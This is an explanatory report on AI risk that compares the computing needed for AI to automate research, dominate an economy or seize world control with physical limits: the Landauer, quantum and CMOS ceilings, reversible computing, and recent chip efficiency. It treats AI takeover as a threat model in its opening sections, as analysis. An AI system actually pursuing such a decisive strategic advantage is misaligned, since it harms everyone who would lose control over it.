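# Whether strategically decisive AI capability lies far below the physical limits of computing

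## What is being compared, and why does the distance matter?

Physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do, and today's chips operate very far from those limits. The limits matter in the study of AI risk because of how they compare with the amount of computing AI would need to carry out research without people, dominate an economy or overpower all its rivals. Nobody knows that amount well. If it is far below the physical limits, those limits will not prevent AI from becoming dangerous, though they might if it is close to them.

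The question grew out of the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) retells the simplest version. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that computers take over the research once they match human researchers. Two years later, their speed doubles. Because they now work twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, at the end of which speed is infinite. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably rule out infinite speed, but that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that reaching those limits would still leave a vastly different world.

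### The units

When a computer adds 2.5 to 4.1, it performs one floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures an amount of computation, like distance, while FLOP/s measures the number of operations per second, like speed. The numbers get long, so this report writes 1e15 for a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a machine six orders of magnitude faster than another is a million times faster.

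Energy efficiency is the number of operations a machine does for each joule of energy it uses. AI hardware in 2026 delivers about 1e12 FLOP per joule. A working estimate for the human brain is 1e15 FLOP/s, an amount of computing called one brain-equivalent, and the hardware draws about 1,000 watts to match it. The brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026). The brain estimate could be off by a factor of 100 either way, so the hardware's draw could be anywhere from 10 watts, half of what the brain uses, to 100 kilowatts. A brain-equivalent measures only the amount of computing, so a machine that reaches it need not think like a person.

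Training compute is the total number of operations used to create a model, and running compute is the number the model needs each time somebody uses it. A project that can train a capable model already has the hardware to run many copies of it. For example, if a model took 1e27 FLOP to train over 100 days, the computers that trained it averaged about 1.2e20 FLOP/s. If one copy needs 1e15 FLOP/s to run, the same computers can run more than 100,000 copies at once.

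Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from a tenth of the operations, a computer running it counts as ten times as large. The multiplier can also depend on scale, because the same idea can help a great deal on a big cluster and hardly at all on a small one. In *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss breakthroughs that help only at large scale. These include the transformer, the design behind present language models.

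### Three thresholds

A threshold here means the amount of computing at which AI could first do one of three things.

AI reaches the research threshold when it can do the work of human researchers, including those who develop AI, without needing people to supply the ideas or run the projects. Reaching this threshold may lead to the others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that a national project racing towards superintelligence would first automate AI development and then use the automated researchers to work on other technologies.

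Economic dominance means that a country, bloc or company that controls AI makes nearly everything the world produces. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 99 per cent of global output. A leader could in principle reach that share by growing faster than everyone else, without attacking anyone.

The takeover threshold is the amount of computing at which an AI system, or a group of people commanding one, could seize control of the world against opposition. To do so, they would need what is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), an actor has this position when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Military superiority is the obvious route, and economic dominance is another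 possible one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also includes the question of whether propaganda and persuasion could achieve this position, and lists the level of intelligence required as an open research question.

Bostrom's definition is relative, so the takeover threshold is harder to specify than the research threshold. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. The threshold depends on the lead over rivals, who can also buy computers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a huge lead is unlikely if well-resourced competitors can steal a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and that slow progress in robotics may hold back the manufacture of decisive weapons. World domination may also require much more capability than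 mass destruction, so an AI could do enormous harm while well short of the takeover threshold.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, complains that his book never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify. FLOP can at least be counted, but they are only a stand-in for intelligence. Hutter argues at length that more speed does not always bring more intelligence. Extra operations help only if the algorithm uses them well, so every threshold expressed in FLOP assumes adequate software.

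### Four kinds of ceiling

People who say that AI is near "the limits of computing", or far from them, can have quite different limits in mind.

Quantum physics sets the most general limit on computing speed. A system with a given amount of energy can change from one distinguishable state to another only so many times a second, whatever it is made of. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) expresses this as a maximum rate of computing proportional to the system's total energy. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an analysis in *MIT Technology Review*, puts the gap in computing speed between current machines and this limit at roughly 35 orders of magnitude.

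Heat sets a lower ceiling on ordinary computers than quantum mechanics does. Erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain small amount of heat, called the Landauer limit after Rolf Landauer, the physicist who derived it in 1961. All ordinary chips erase information as they run, which makes their computing irreversible. Reversible computing is designed to avoid erasure, so it would escape this ceiling but not the quantum one. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* describes limits on the Landauer scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

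The next ceiling down is the best that can be done with CMOS, the transistor technology used in almost all current chips. This is an engineering limit, and a different technology could exceed it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that even an optimal silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits. The slowing of Moore's law, the long-standing trend towards denser transistors, is evidence about this ceiling but not about the quantum one.

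The supply of energy and factories separately limits how many chips anyone can make and power. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* calculates the power available for computing by multiplying a facility's power by the fraction left after conversion and wiring losses, and then by COP/(1 + COP), where COP is the heat that the cooling plant removes per unit of electricity it uses. For example, a 100-megawatt data centre with a COP of 4 that loses a tenth of its power on the way to the chips has 72 megawatts left for computing, enough for 72,000 brain-equivalents at 1e12 FLOP per joule. Better chips or a second data centre would raise that number.

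Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever better computer, from an outward explosion, in which ever more matter becomes computers of the same quality. The quantum, heat and CMOS ceilings limit inward growth, while the supply of energy and factories limits outward growth. An AI project held back in one kind of growth can often compensate with the other.

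### The argument in steps

With thresholds on one side and ceilings on the other, the argument runs as follows.

1. Reaching a given threshold takes an amount of computing T.
2. A given ceiling allows an amount B.
3. T is far smaller than B.
4. Therefore that ceiling does not prevent AI from reaching the threshold.

Suppose, for illustration, that a threshold required a million brain-equivalents running at once, so that T is 1e21 FLOP/s. At 1e12 FLOP per joule, this would take a gigawatt, about the output of one large power station. If chips reached the heat ceiling, which Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts at roughly 3e19 FLOP per joule, it would take about 33 watts. If T were anything like this, the heat ceiling would not prevent AI from reaching the threshold, but the difficulty of supplying a gigawatt might.

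The argument is valid, and nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing values for T and B, which must be in the same unit. The heat ceiling is measured in operations per joule, so converting it to a speed requires an assumption about available power. Comparing a training run's total operations with a speed requires an assumption about how long the run can last. Both T and B are also uncertain by orders of magnitude, so the safe comparison is between the highest plausible T and the lowest plausible B. Better software can lower T by reaching the same capability with fewer operations, which widens the gap to the ceiling without any change in hardware. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, users set the requirements for full automation and the limits of hardware efficiency as separate inputs.

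The conclusion applies to each ceiling separately. The lowest ceiling sets the limit, so a threshold 35 orders of magnitude below the quantum ceiling could still be out of reach if the world can't build enough chip factories. The conclusion also doesn't mean that AI will reach the threshold. Missing data, regulation, war or lack of interest could each prevent that, even if the physical limits are far higher.

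A ceiling that doesn't prevent the danger can still affect what happens afterwards. In Hutter's series of doublings, a ceiling four times above human level stops the process after two doublings, which take three years. A ceiling a million times above human level allows about twenty doublings and stops the process about two minutes before the four years are up. The machines match human researchers on the same day in both cases, but living alongside machines a million times as fast as people would be very different from living alongside machines only four times as fast.

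AI progress would likely slow before reaching physical limits, and Forethought's self-described rough note on those limits says diminishing returns could slow it much earlier. The note adds that very high limits would permit extreme capabilities and an extreme pace of progress on the way to them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns against tacitly assuming that an explosion stops only at the limits of intelligence itself, because that assumption leads people to picture the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. An explosion that stalled much lower could still end far above human ability. The distance from a threshold to a ceiling therefore affects how strong AI eventually becomes and how quickly it gets there, even where it doesn't affect whether AI crosses the threshold.

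### Three views of the distance

Some writers think the physical limits have no practical bearing on the risk, because they are so remote and an AI could become dangerous far below them. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that physics permits minds at least tens of thousands of times faster than ours, and that strong superiority on just one or two dimensions might be decisive.

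Jacob Cannell disputes the size of the gap, arguing in the essay *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is already close to the practical limit for conventional, irreversible hardware. On this view, matching the brain would use up most of the available improvement and leave little for a sudden leap. Cannell still considers AI dangerous, and argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that it is more likely to end humanity through gradual economic displacement.

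Others can accept the whole argument about physics and still expect something else to limit progress first. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026) reports that Bob McGrew, who formerly led research at OpenAI, says laboratories, construction and the supply of chips hold progress back more than any shortage of researchers. He estimates that AI developers now get about 35 per cent of the discoveries they could from their chips, and that fully automated researchers might raise that to 90 per cent, a large but one-time gain.

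## Where do the physical ceilings on computing lie?

The heat and quantum ceilings follow from a few constants of nature, so physicists can calculate them without knowing how anyone will build future computers.

### The heat from one erased bit

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. If there are W equally likely arrangements, the entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin) and ln is the natural logarithm.

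Take a memory that holds one bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. It has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2. Resetting it to 0 leaves one possible state, and because ln 1 is zero, the memory's entropy falls to zero. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. They gain it as heat, and at temperature T this takes

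Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, erasing one bit takes at least 1.38e-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9e-21 joules. One joule is therefore enough to erase at most 3.5e20 bits.

Ordinary chips erase bits even when the program has no instruction to erase them. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so once the inputs are gone, nobody can work out what they were.

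Cooling a computer reduces the heat it gives off per erasure, but the energy needed for refrigeration cancels the saving. By the formula, an erasure at 3 kelvin gives off a hundredth as much heat as one at 300 kelvin. A refrigerator then has to move that heat up to room temperature, and even a perfect one turns each joule released at 3 kelvin into 100 joules at 300 kelvin. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) makes this point about chip cooling in general and adds that real refrigerators do much worse than perfect ones.

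### Fifty years to a test

For about fifty years nobody could test Landauer's argument, and some physicists and philosophers doubted it. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer ran the clearest experiment, reported in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014). They suspended a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide in water, tracked it with a camera, and used electrodes to push it as if it sat in a landscape with two valleys, one for each value of a bit.

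To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the ridge between the valleys, tilted the landscape to the right, raised the ridge again and removed the tilt. The particle ended up on the right wherever it had started. The average work fell as they slowed the cycle down, and extrapolating to an infinitely slow cycle gave 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, compared with the predicted kT ln 2, or 0.693 kT. A control without the tilt, in which the particle could finish on either side and no information was lost, took only 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Single erasures sometimes took less work than the limit because random kicks from the water helped move the particle, but the limit applies only to the average.

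Other set-ups agree. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe the first test, which used a glass bead in a laser trap and gave a fitted value of 0.72 kT. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, store a bit in the position of a tiny vibrating lever, and report that slow erasures on it match the limit to within 1 per cent. These take about a fifth of a second. For slow erasures, the average work follows

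W = kT (ln 2 + B/τ),

where τ is the duration and B depends on the device and the method. With the group's simplest method, B is 4.2 vibrations of the lever. An erasure lasting ten vibrations, or 9 milliseconds, then costs about 1.1 kT, which is 60 per cent above the limit.

*Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026) reports erasures at 78 per cent of the limit, but this is not a violation, because the feedback loop controlling the memory had cooled it, and a colder memory has a lower limit. Experiments testing the limit count the work done on the memory and leave out the cameras, lasers and computers around it, which use vastly more energy. They confirm the law, but nobody has built a computer that runs anywhere near the limit.

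The memory in ordinary computers can't reach the Landauer limit. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, counted single electrons entering and leaving a silicon memory cell at room temperature. Every erasure they measured gave off more heat than the limit, however slowly they worked, and the excess grew as they made the erasure more reliable. The particle in Jun's experiment can rest in either valley, but a memory cell of this kind has only one resting charge. It represents both 0 and 1 by holding the charge away from that point, which stores energy as stretching a spring does. When the erasure starts, that energy becomes heat. Shimizu and colleagues think the same constraint probably applies across most modern electronics, so getting close to the limit would take a different kind of circuit.

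### From bits to FLOP

The Landauer limit sets a minimum energy per erased bit, while estimates of what AI needs are given in FLOP. Comparing the two requires an estimate of how many bits each floating-point operation erases.

1. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers, 16 bits in all.
2. It puts out one 8-bit number, so it loses 8 bits.
3. Intermediate steps lose a little more, which brings the total to roughly 10.
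4. A joule pays for about 3e20 erasures, so it pays for about 3e19 operations.

Forethought assumes that present chips deliver 1e13 FLOP per joule, which puts the ceiling about 3 million times above current efficiency. With the working figure of 1e12 FLOP per joule for AI hardware in 2026, the ceiling is about 30 million times above current efficiency.

Ten erasures is close to the fewest an 8-bit operation could need if it discards its inputs. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, puts the loss for an N-bit operation between N bits, for an ideal design, and a more realistic N log N. For 8 bits that is 8 to 24, taking the logarithm to base 2. (Takahashi's own worked example, for 10 bits, arrives at 1e-18 joules per operation, about ten times what the formula gives.)

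Counting logic gates gives a more cautious estimate. If each gate erases about one bit, an operation uses at least kT ln 2 of energy per gate. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks* lists gate counts for common integer multiplier designs, and the table below converts two of these counts into operations per joule at 300 kelvin. The number of gates grows roughly with the square of the precision, because multiplying two numbers requires combining every digit of one with every digit of the other.

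| Precision | Gates, compact design (Wallace and Booth) | Operations per joule | Gates, larger design (serial-parallel) | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 33 | 1.1e19 | 384 | 9e17 |
| 16-bit | 221 | 1.6e18 | 1,536 | 2.3e17 |
| 32-bit | 1,077 | 3.2e17 | 6,144 | 6e16 |

The estimated ceiling differs by a factor of about 500 between Forethought's figure and the bottom right-hand corner of the table. AI falls near the top of the table because neural networks tolerate low precision. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) note in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that training can work with 8 or even 4 bits.

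A real processor also has control circuitry around its multipliers. Ho and colleagues look at Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip with 80 billion transistors. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, the chip has about ten times as many transistors for each operation as a bare multiplier would need.

Reliability also requires energy. A bit that takes only kT ln 2 to erase has an energy barrier so low that the random motion of atoms will soon flip it. Ho and colleagues estimate that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy, which an ordinary chip dissipates whenever it switches. Using 100 times as much energy would lower Forethought's figure from 3e19 to 3e17 FLOP per joule.

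At 3e19 FLOP per joule, a machine that runs on 20 watts, like the brain, would perform 20 × 3e19 = 6e20 FLOP/s, or 600,000 brain-equivalents. Because the brain's computing speed is uncertain, the figure could be anywhere between 6,000 and 60 million. The hundredfold margin for reliability lowers the central figure to 6,000. Also using the larger 32-bit design lowers it to about 11, or to a tenth of one brain-equivalent if the brain does 1e17 FLOP/s. Nobody would design an AI chip that way, but such a chip would still be more than 500 times as efficient as the hardware of 2026. These figures don't show how close the brain itself is to the limit, which depends on how many bits it erases.

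### Computing without erasing

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must give off kT ln 2 of heat. Landauer showed that this requirement applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because the input can be inferred from the output. Jun's control experiment illustrates the same principle, since moving the particle without erasing anything took almost no work.

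The AND gate can also be made reversible by keeping its inputs. The Toffoli gate does this with three input bits and three output bits. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if both of the others are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it comes out as the AND of the first two, and running the gate again restores the original bits. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explains that circuits for any calculation can be built from this gate alone, and credits Charles Bennett with showing in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely in reversible steps. The computer would accumulate a lot of scratch work, so it copies out its answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the scratch memory to its blank state without erasing it. The energy goes back to a store such as a battery.

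The first drawback is lower speed. A reversible step completed in a finite time still gives off some heat, and as in the erasure experiments, that heat is roughly inversely proportional to the time the step takes. If a machine runs at a tenth of the speed, each step gives off about a tenth as much heat, but the machine needs ten times as many parts to do the same work per second. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, a reversible-computing researcher then at Sandia National Laboratories, called improving this trade-off the biggest challenge in the field. He knew of no fundamental limit on how far it could be improved, but thought there might be one.

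Reversible programs can also need more memory and more operations than ordinary ones. Frank said that little research existed on how much more. Some tasks, such as simulating a reversible physical system, don't need substantially more of either. For others, the best design would be only partly reversible.

Computing with very little heat requires a supply of blank memory. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* shows that a machine can copy data into a row of zeros while giving off arbitrarily little heat, provided the zeros are already there. A machine in continuous use runs out of zeros and has to erase old results to make more, which releases kT ln 2 of heat per bit. This is still far less heat than it would release by erasing data at every step. If a calculation takes a trillion steps and produces a 1,000-bit answer, the machine eventually has to erase 1,000 bits instead of a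 trillion or more.

Errors also set a minimum on the energy computing needs. Lloyd points out that correcting an error means expelling a bit of unwanted information, which again takes kT ln 2 of energy. If one gate operation in a million went wrong, a joule could power at most 3.5e26 gate operations, a million times the limit for irreversible gates.

Reversible hardware is far behind the theory. Lloyd cited electronic circuits that already used reversible logic to cut their heat considerably. Twenty years later, Frank described the closest things to a fast and very efficient reversible system as rudimentary, on the level of simple oscillators. He estimated total spending on the field at tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions on conventional computing, and thought the transition could take decades even after researchers solved the fundamental problems. Frank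 later joined Vaire Computing, a start-up that in 2025 demonstrated a test chip able to recover part of the energy its circuits use. That chip is far from a processor that could train or run a large AI model, so for now the Landauer limit remains the more useful ceiling for forecasts.

### The quantum ceiling

A reversible computer would still have a top speed. In quantum mechanics, a changing system is a mixture of components that oscillate at rates proportional to their energies. The system reaches a new, fully distinguishable state when the components have drifted far enough out of step, and with little energy they drift slowly. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that the change takes at least

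t = h/4E,

where h is Planck's constant (6.6e-34 joule-seconds) and E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have. A system flipping back and forth between two states can therefore make at most 4E/h changes a second, or 6e33 for each joule. For a long sequence of different states the maximum is half that, about 3e33.

Unlike the joules in the Landauer limit, these joules are not used up, so a computer containing one joule could in principle make 3e33 changes per second indefinitely. This ceiling therefore limits the speed of computing for a given mass or energy, and can't be read as FLOP per joule of electricity.

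A kilogram of matter can contain at most its rest energy, E = mc², or 9e16 joules. Hans-Joachim Bremermann used this in 1962 to derive a limit of mc²/h, which is 1.36e50 bits per second for one kilogram. Lloyd reports that critics faulted the derivation, partly for misreading the uncertainty principle. Lloyd applies the Margolus-Levitin formula to the same energy and finds that a one-kilogram computer can perform at most 4mc²/h = 5.4e50 logic operations a second, four times Bremermann's number. The H100 does about 1e15 16-bit operations a second, which is consistent with the gap of 35 orders of magnitude given earlier.

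The total number of operations per second does not depend on how the designer divides the machine's energy among its gates, because dividing it among a thousand times as many gates makes each gate a thousand times slower.

Nobody, including Lloyd, expects to build Lloyd's computer. Nearly all the energy in an ordinary computer is in the mass of its particles, and releasing it would mean converting the whole machine into radiation. Confined to one litre, the computer would be at about 600 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to remove its errors, and even with fewer than one error in 10 billion operations, the power flowing through it would be 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits.

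Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stays solid, which contains about 1e25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored a bit and the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons did the computing, the machine could perform about 1e40 operations a second. This is ten orders of magnitude below the first figure but still extremely fast. Reading out the memory would be a serious problem, because at 1e12 bits a second, reading even 1e23 bits once would take thousands of years.

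The quantum ceiling is not fully settled. Margolus and Levitin's theorem limits how quickly a system can move between fully distinct states, but some later theorists have described schemes that could in principle compute with arbitrarily little energy per step. If they are right, the true ceiling is higher than the formula gives.

### The ceilings side by side

The table below gives the ceilings in brain-equivalents and includes present hardware and Ho and colleagues' estimate for the best possible CMOS chip for comparison. Rows in FLOP per joule assume a 20-watt machine. Rows in FLOP/s per kilogram assume 33 logic operations for each FLOP, the gate count of the compact 8-bit multiplier. Every figure in the last column could be 100 times higher or lower, because the estimate for the brain is uncertain by that factor.

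| Ceiling | Value | Brain-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| AI hardware in 2026, for comparison | 1e12 FLOP per joule | 0.02 on 20 watts |
| Best possible CMOS chip, 4-bit | 5e15 FLOP per joule | about 90 on 20 watts |
| Landauer limit, 32-bit, larger design | 6e16 FLOP per joule | about 1,100 on 20 watts |
| Landauer limit, 8-bit, with a hundredfold margin for reliability | 3e17 FLOP per joule | 6,000 on 20 watts |
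| Landauer limit, 8-bit, 10 erasures per operation | 3e19 FLOP per joule | 600,000 on 20 watts |
| Reversible computing | no fixed limit known | unknown |
| Lloyd's computer of ordinary matter | 3e38 FLOP/s per kilogram | 3e23 per kilogram |
| Bremermann's limit, counting each bit as one logic operation | 4e48 FLOP/s per kilogram | 4e33 per kilogram |
| Lloyd's computer with all its mass as energy | 1.6e49 FLOP/s per kilogram | 1.6e34 per kilogram |

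## How far can ordinary AI chips still improve?

The best possible CMOS chip would be about 5,000 times as energy-efficient as the working figure for AI hardware in 2026. Better chips could close only part of that gap, because the CMOS estimate describes a chip doing 4-bit arithmetic at full speed, while the working figure describes what a whole data centre delivers.

### Where the energy goes

A transistor in a CMOS chip is a switch controlled by electric charge. The circuit turns it on by putting charge on its gate and turns it off by draining that charge, which releases the stored energy as heat. The wires between transistors also store charge, so every change of signal on a wire also uses energy. Chips lose further energy to leakage, a small current that flows through a transistor even when it is off.

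Wires have become a larger obstacle to reducing a chip's energy use as transistors have shrunk. A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, but a given length of wire takes about as much energy to charge as it did fifteen years ago, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 measurement in which wires accounted for about half of the energy used for switching and signalling, and they think the share has probably grown since.

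Ho and colleagues leave leakage out of their final model because chipmakers moved in the 2010s to fin-shaped transistors, which leak far less than older designs. If each of the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked as much as some of those older designs did, the chip would waste 520 watts, about three quarters of its 700-watt rating. With fin-shaped transistors, the same calculation gives about a hundredth of a watt.

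### The model step by step

Their model adds up the other two losses for one 4-bit operation:

E = Q × n + C × L × n × V²

The first term is the switching energy, where Q is the energy lost per switch and n is the number of transistors that switch. The second is the wire energy, assuming one wire per switching transistor, where L is the average wire length, C is the capacitance per metre of wire (the charge stored per volt) and V is the supply voltage. The efficiency in FLOP per joule is 1/E.

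| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3e-20 to 1e-18 joules | Landauer limit plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches per operation, n | 30 to 3,000 | Size of a 4-bit multiplier |
| Capacitance, C | 2e-11 to 2e-10 farads per metre | A tenth of today's value, up to today's value |
| Wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the spacing of future transistors |
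| Voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Circuit studies and an industry forecast; chips now use about 0.7 |

The range for n comes from a published multiplier design:

1. The design needs 368 transistors, which Ho and colleagues trim to 300 because engineers can usually save a few by optimising the circuit as a whole.
2. In working chips only about a tenth of the transistors switch in any one clock cycle, which gives the lower figure of 30.
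3. Control circuits can multiply the transistor count by ten. If nearly all of those transistors also switched, n would be 3,000.

At the middle of every range, on a logarithmic scale, switching takes 5.2e-17 joules and the wires take 5.5e-17. One joule is then enough for about 9e15 operations. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from all the ranges many times over, and their central estimate is 4.7e15. It is lower because in many draws one of the two losses comes out far above its midpoint and dominates the total. (For the wires alone, the paper gives a best case of 1.3e18 FLOP per joule, but its own ranges multiply out to 1.3e19.)

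Ho and colleagues converted their 4-bit estimate to 16 bits to compare it with the H100, which managed 1.4e12 FLOP per joule at that precision. A 16-bit multiplier needs about 16 times as many gates as a 4-bit one, so they divided by 16 and got 2.9e14 FLOP per joule, roughly 200 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so one standard deviation either way gives roughly the 50 to 1,000 times quoted in their summary. If the distribution is close to bell-shaped, the true limit has about a one-in-three chance of lying outside that range.

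Most of the spread comes from n, which varies by a factor of 100 and multiplies both terms, while each of the other quantities affects only one. n is drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale across that range, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.58 orders of magnitude, so it accounts for about two thirds of the variance. The biggest uncertainty is therefore how much control circuitry a useful AI chip can do without, and a chip that does only one kind of arithmetic needs less of it.

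The estimate is generous in at least two ways. Some engineers think practical chips need 0.2 volts to keep leakage low and another 0.3 to push enough current through, or at least 0.5 in total. At 0.5 volts, with everything else at its midpoint, the estimate falls from 9e15 to 3.5e15. The model also counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, not the long ones that lead to memory.

Even so, the ceiling allows an enormous amount of computing. Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at 2.9e14 FLOP per joule could do about 1e35 FLOP in a year if they had as much energy as the world used in 2021. That is about ten billion times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

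### Chips since the H100

A chip's peak efficiency is its peak speed divided by its rated power. For NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, both figures come from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, in *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* and *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. The speeds for the newer Rubin chip come from NVIDIA, but its power is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives 2,300 watts, raised from an earlier 1,800. The H100's 8-bit speed comes from *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a 2023 Hot Chips talk by NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally.

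| Chip | Rated power | 16-bit FLOP per joule | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 1.4e12 | 2.9e12 | not offered |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 1,200 W | 2.1e12 | 4.2e12 | 8.3e12 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 1,400 W | 1.8e12 | 3.6e12 | 1.1e13 |
| Rubin | 2,300 W | 1.7e12 | 7.6e12 | 1.5e13 |

These are "dense" speeds, meaning the chip carries out every operation counted. Makers also advertise higher "sparse" speeds, which include multiplications by zero that the chip skips. NVIDIA's headline figure for Rubin, 50 million billion 4-bit operations a second, is sparse, and the dense figure is 35 million billion.

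From Blackwell to Rubin, efficiency per chip rose by a factor of about 1.8 at 4 and 8 bits but fell by about a sixth at 16 bits. These figures rely on a chip power rating known only from a press report, so they should be checked against the power needs of whole systems. NVIDIA rates a 72-chip Rubin rack at 227 kilowatts, or 3.15 kilowatts per chip, while a Blackwell server needs about 1.84 kilowatts per chip. On this basis, efficiency doubled at 4 and 8 bits and fell by 7 per cent at 16 bits.

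*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on how much computing a civilisation's energy could support, concludes that Rubin's efficiency per chip is not strictly higher than Blackwell's. But Sharma gives Blackwell's efficiency as 4e13 sparse 4-bit operations per joule. According to NVIDIA, the chip does 2e16 of these operations per second, which is only 2e13 per joule at the 1 kilowatt Sharma assumes. Sharma's figure for Rubin is 2.5e13, so Rubin is more efficient once the Blackwell figure is corrected.

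The fall at 16 bits probably reflects how NVIDIA chose to divide up the chip. Blackwell runs 16-bit arithmetic at a quarter of its 4-bit speed, and Rubin at about a ninth. NVIDIA made the same kind of choice with Blackwell Ultra. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps*, that chip gained 50 per cent at 4 bits but lost much of its speed in other formats, and the gain didn't come from faster clocks or better silicon.

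Efficiency rose about elevenfold from the H100 at 16 bits to Rubin at 4 bits. Better technology and design account for a factor of 2.7, the gain when both chips are compared at 8 bits. Lower precision accounts for the remaining factor of four.

Dally's talk gives a similar breakdown for an earlier decade, in which NVIDIA's chips became about 1,000 times as fast at running AI models. Simpler number formats contributed a factor of about 16, instructions that do more arithmetic at once about 12.5, and better manufacturing processes only about 2.5. These figures measure speed, which also rises when a chip draws more power, but they show that little of the gain came from better transistors.

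The gains from lowering precision will run out, since a 4-bit number has few bits left to remove. Rubin has a mode that stores each of a model's parameters, or weights, in about 3 bits, but *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that the chip converts them back to 8 bits before multiplying. The mode saves memory and data movement but doesn't make the arithmetic more efficient.

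### Why data centres deliver less than the peak

Sharma chose a round working figure of 1e12 FLOP per joule, below the manufacturers' peak figures, to allow for data movement, networks, cooling and idle circuits. Readers can use the table to check whether this is reasonable.

At 8-bit precision, a GB200 peaks at 4.2e12 FLOP per joule, counting only the power it uses itself. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that, in data centres using this hardware, other parts of the server multiply the power by 1.53, networking and management equipment by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by 1.4. The combined factor is 2.44, so only about 41 per cent of the electricity reaches the AI chips. This lowers peak efficiency to 1.7e12 FLOP per joule for the whole data centre, or 1e12 if the chips average 60 per cent of their peak speed.

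Whether chips get close to 60 per cent depends mostly on memory. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (a picojoule is 1e-12 joules). Moving one bit across the chip takes about 0.6 picojoules, and fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5. On-chip memory is faster, but it takes up so much space that an H100's main cache holds only 50 megabytes, compared with 80 gigabytes of main memory.

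A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. In the simplest designs, it uses every parameter once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. Fetching an 8-bit parameter takes 40 picojoules, or 20 for each of the two operations, and this alone limits efficiency to 5e10 FLOP per joule. A chip serving 100 users at once can fetch each parameter once and use it 100 times, which raises the limit to 5e12 FLOP per joule.

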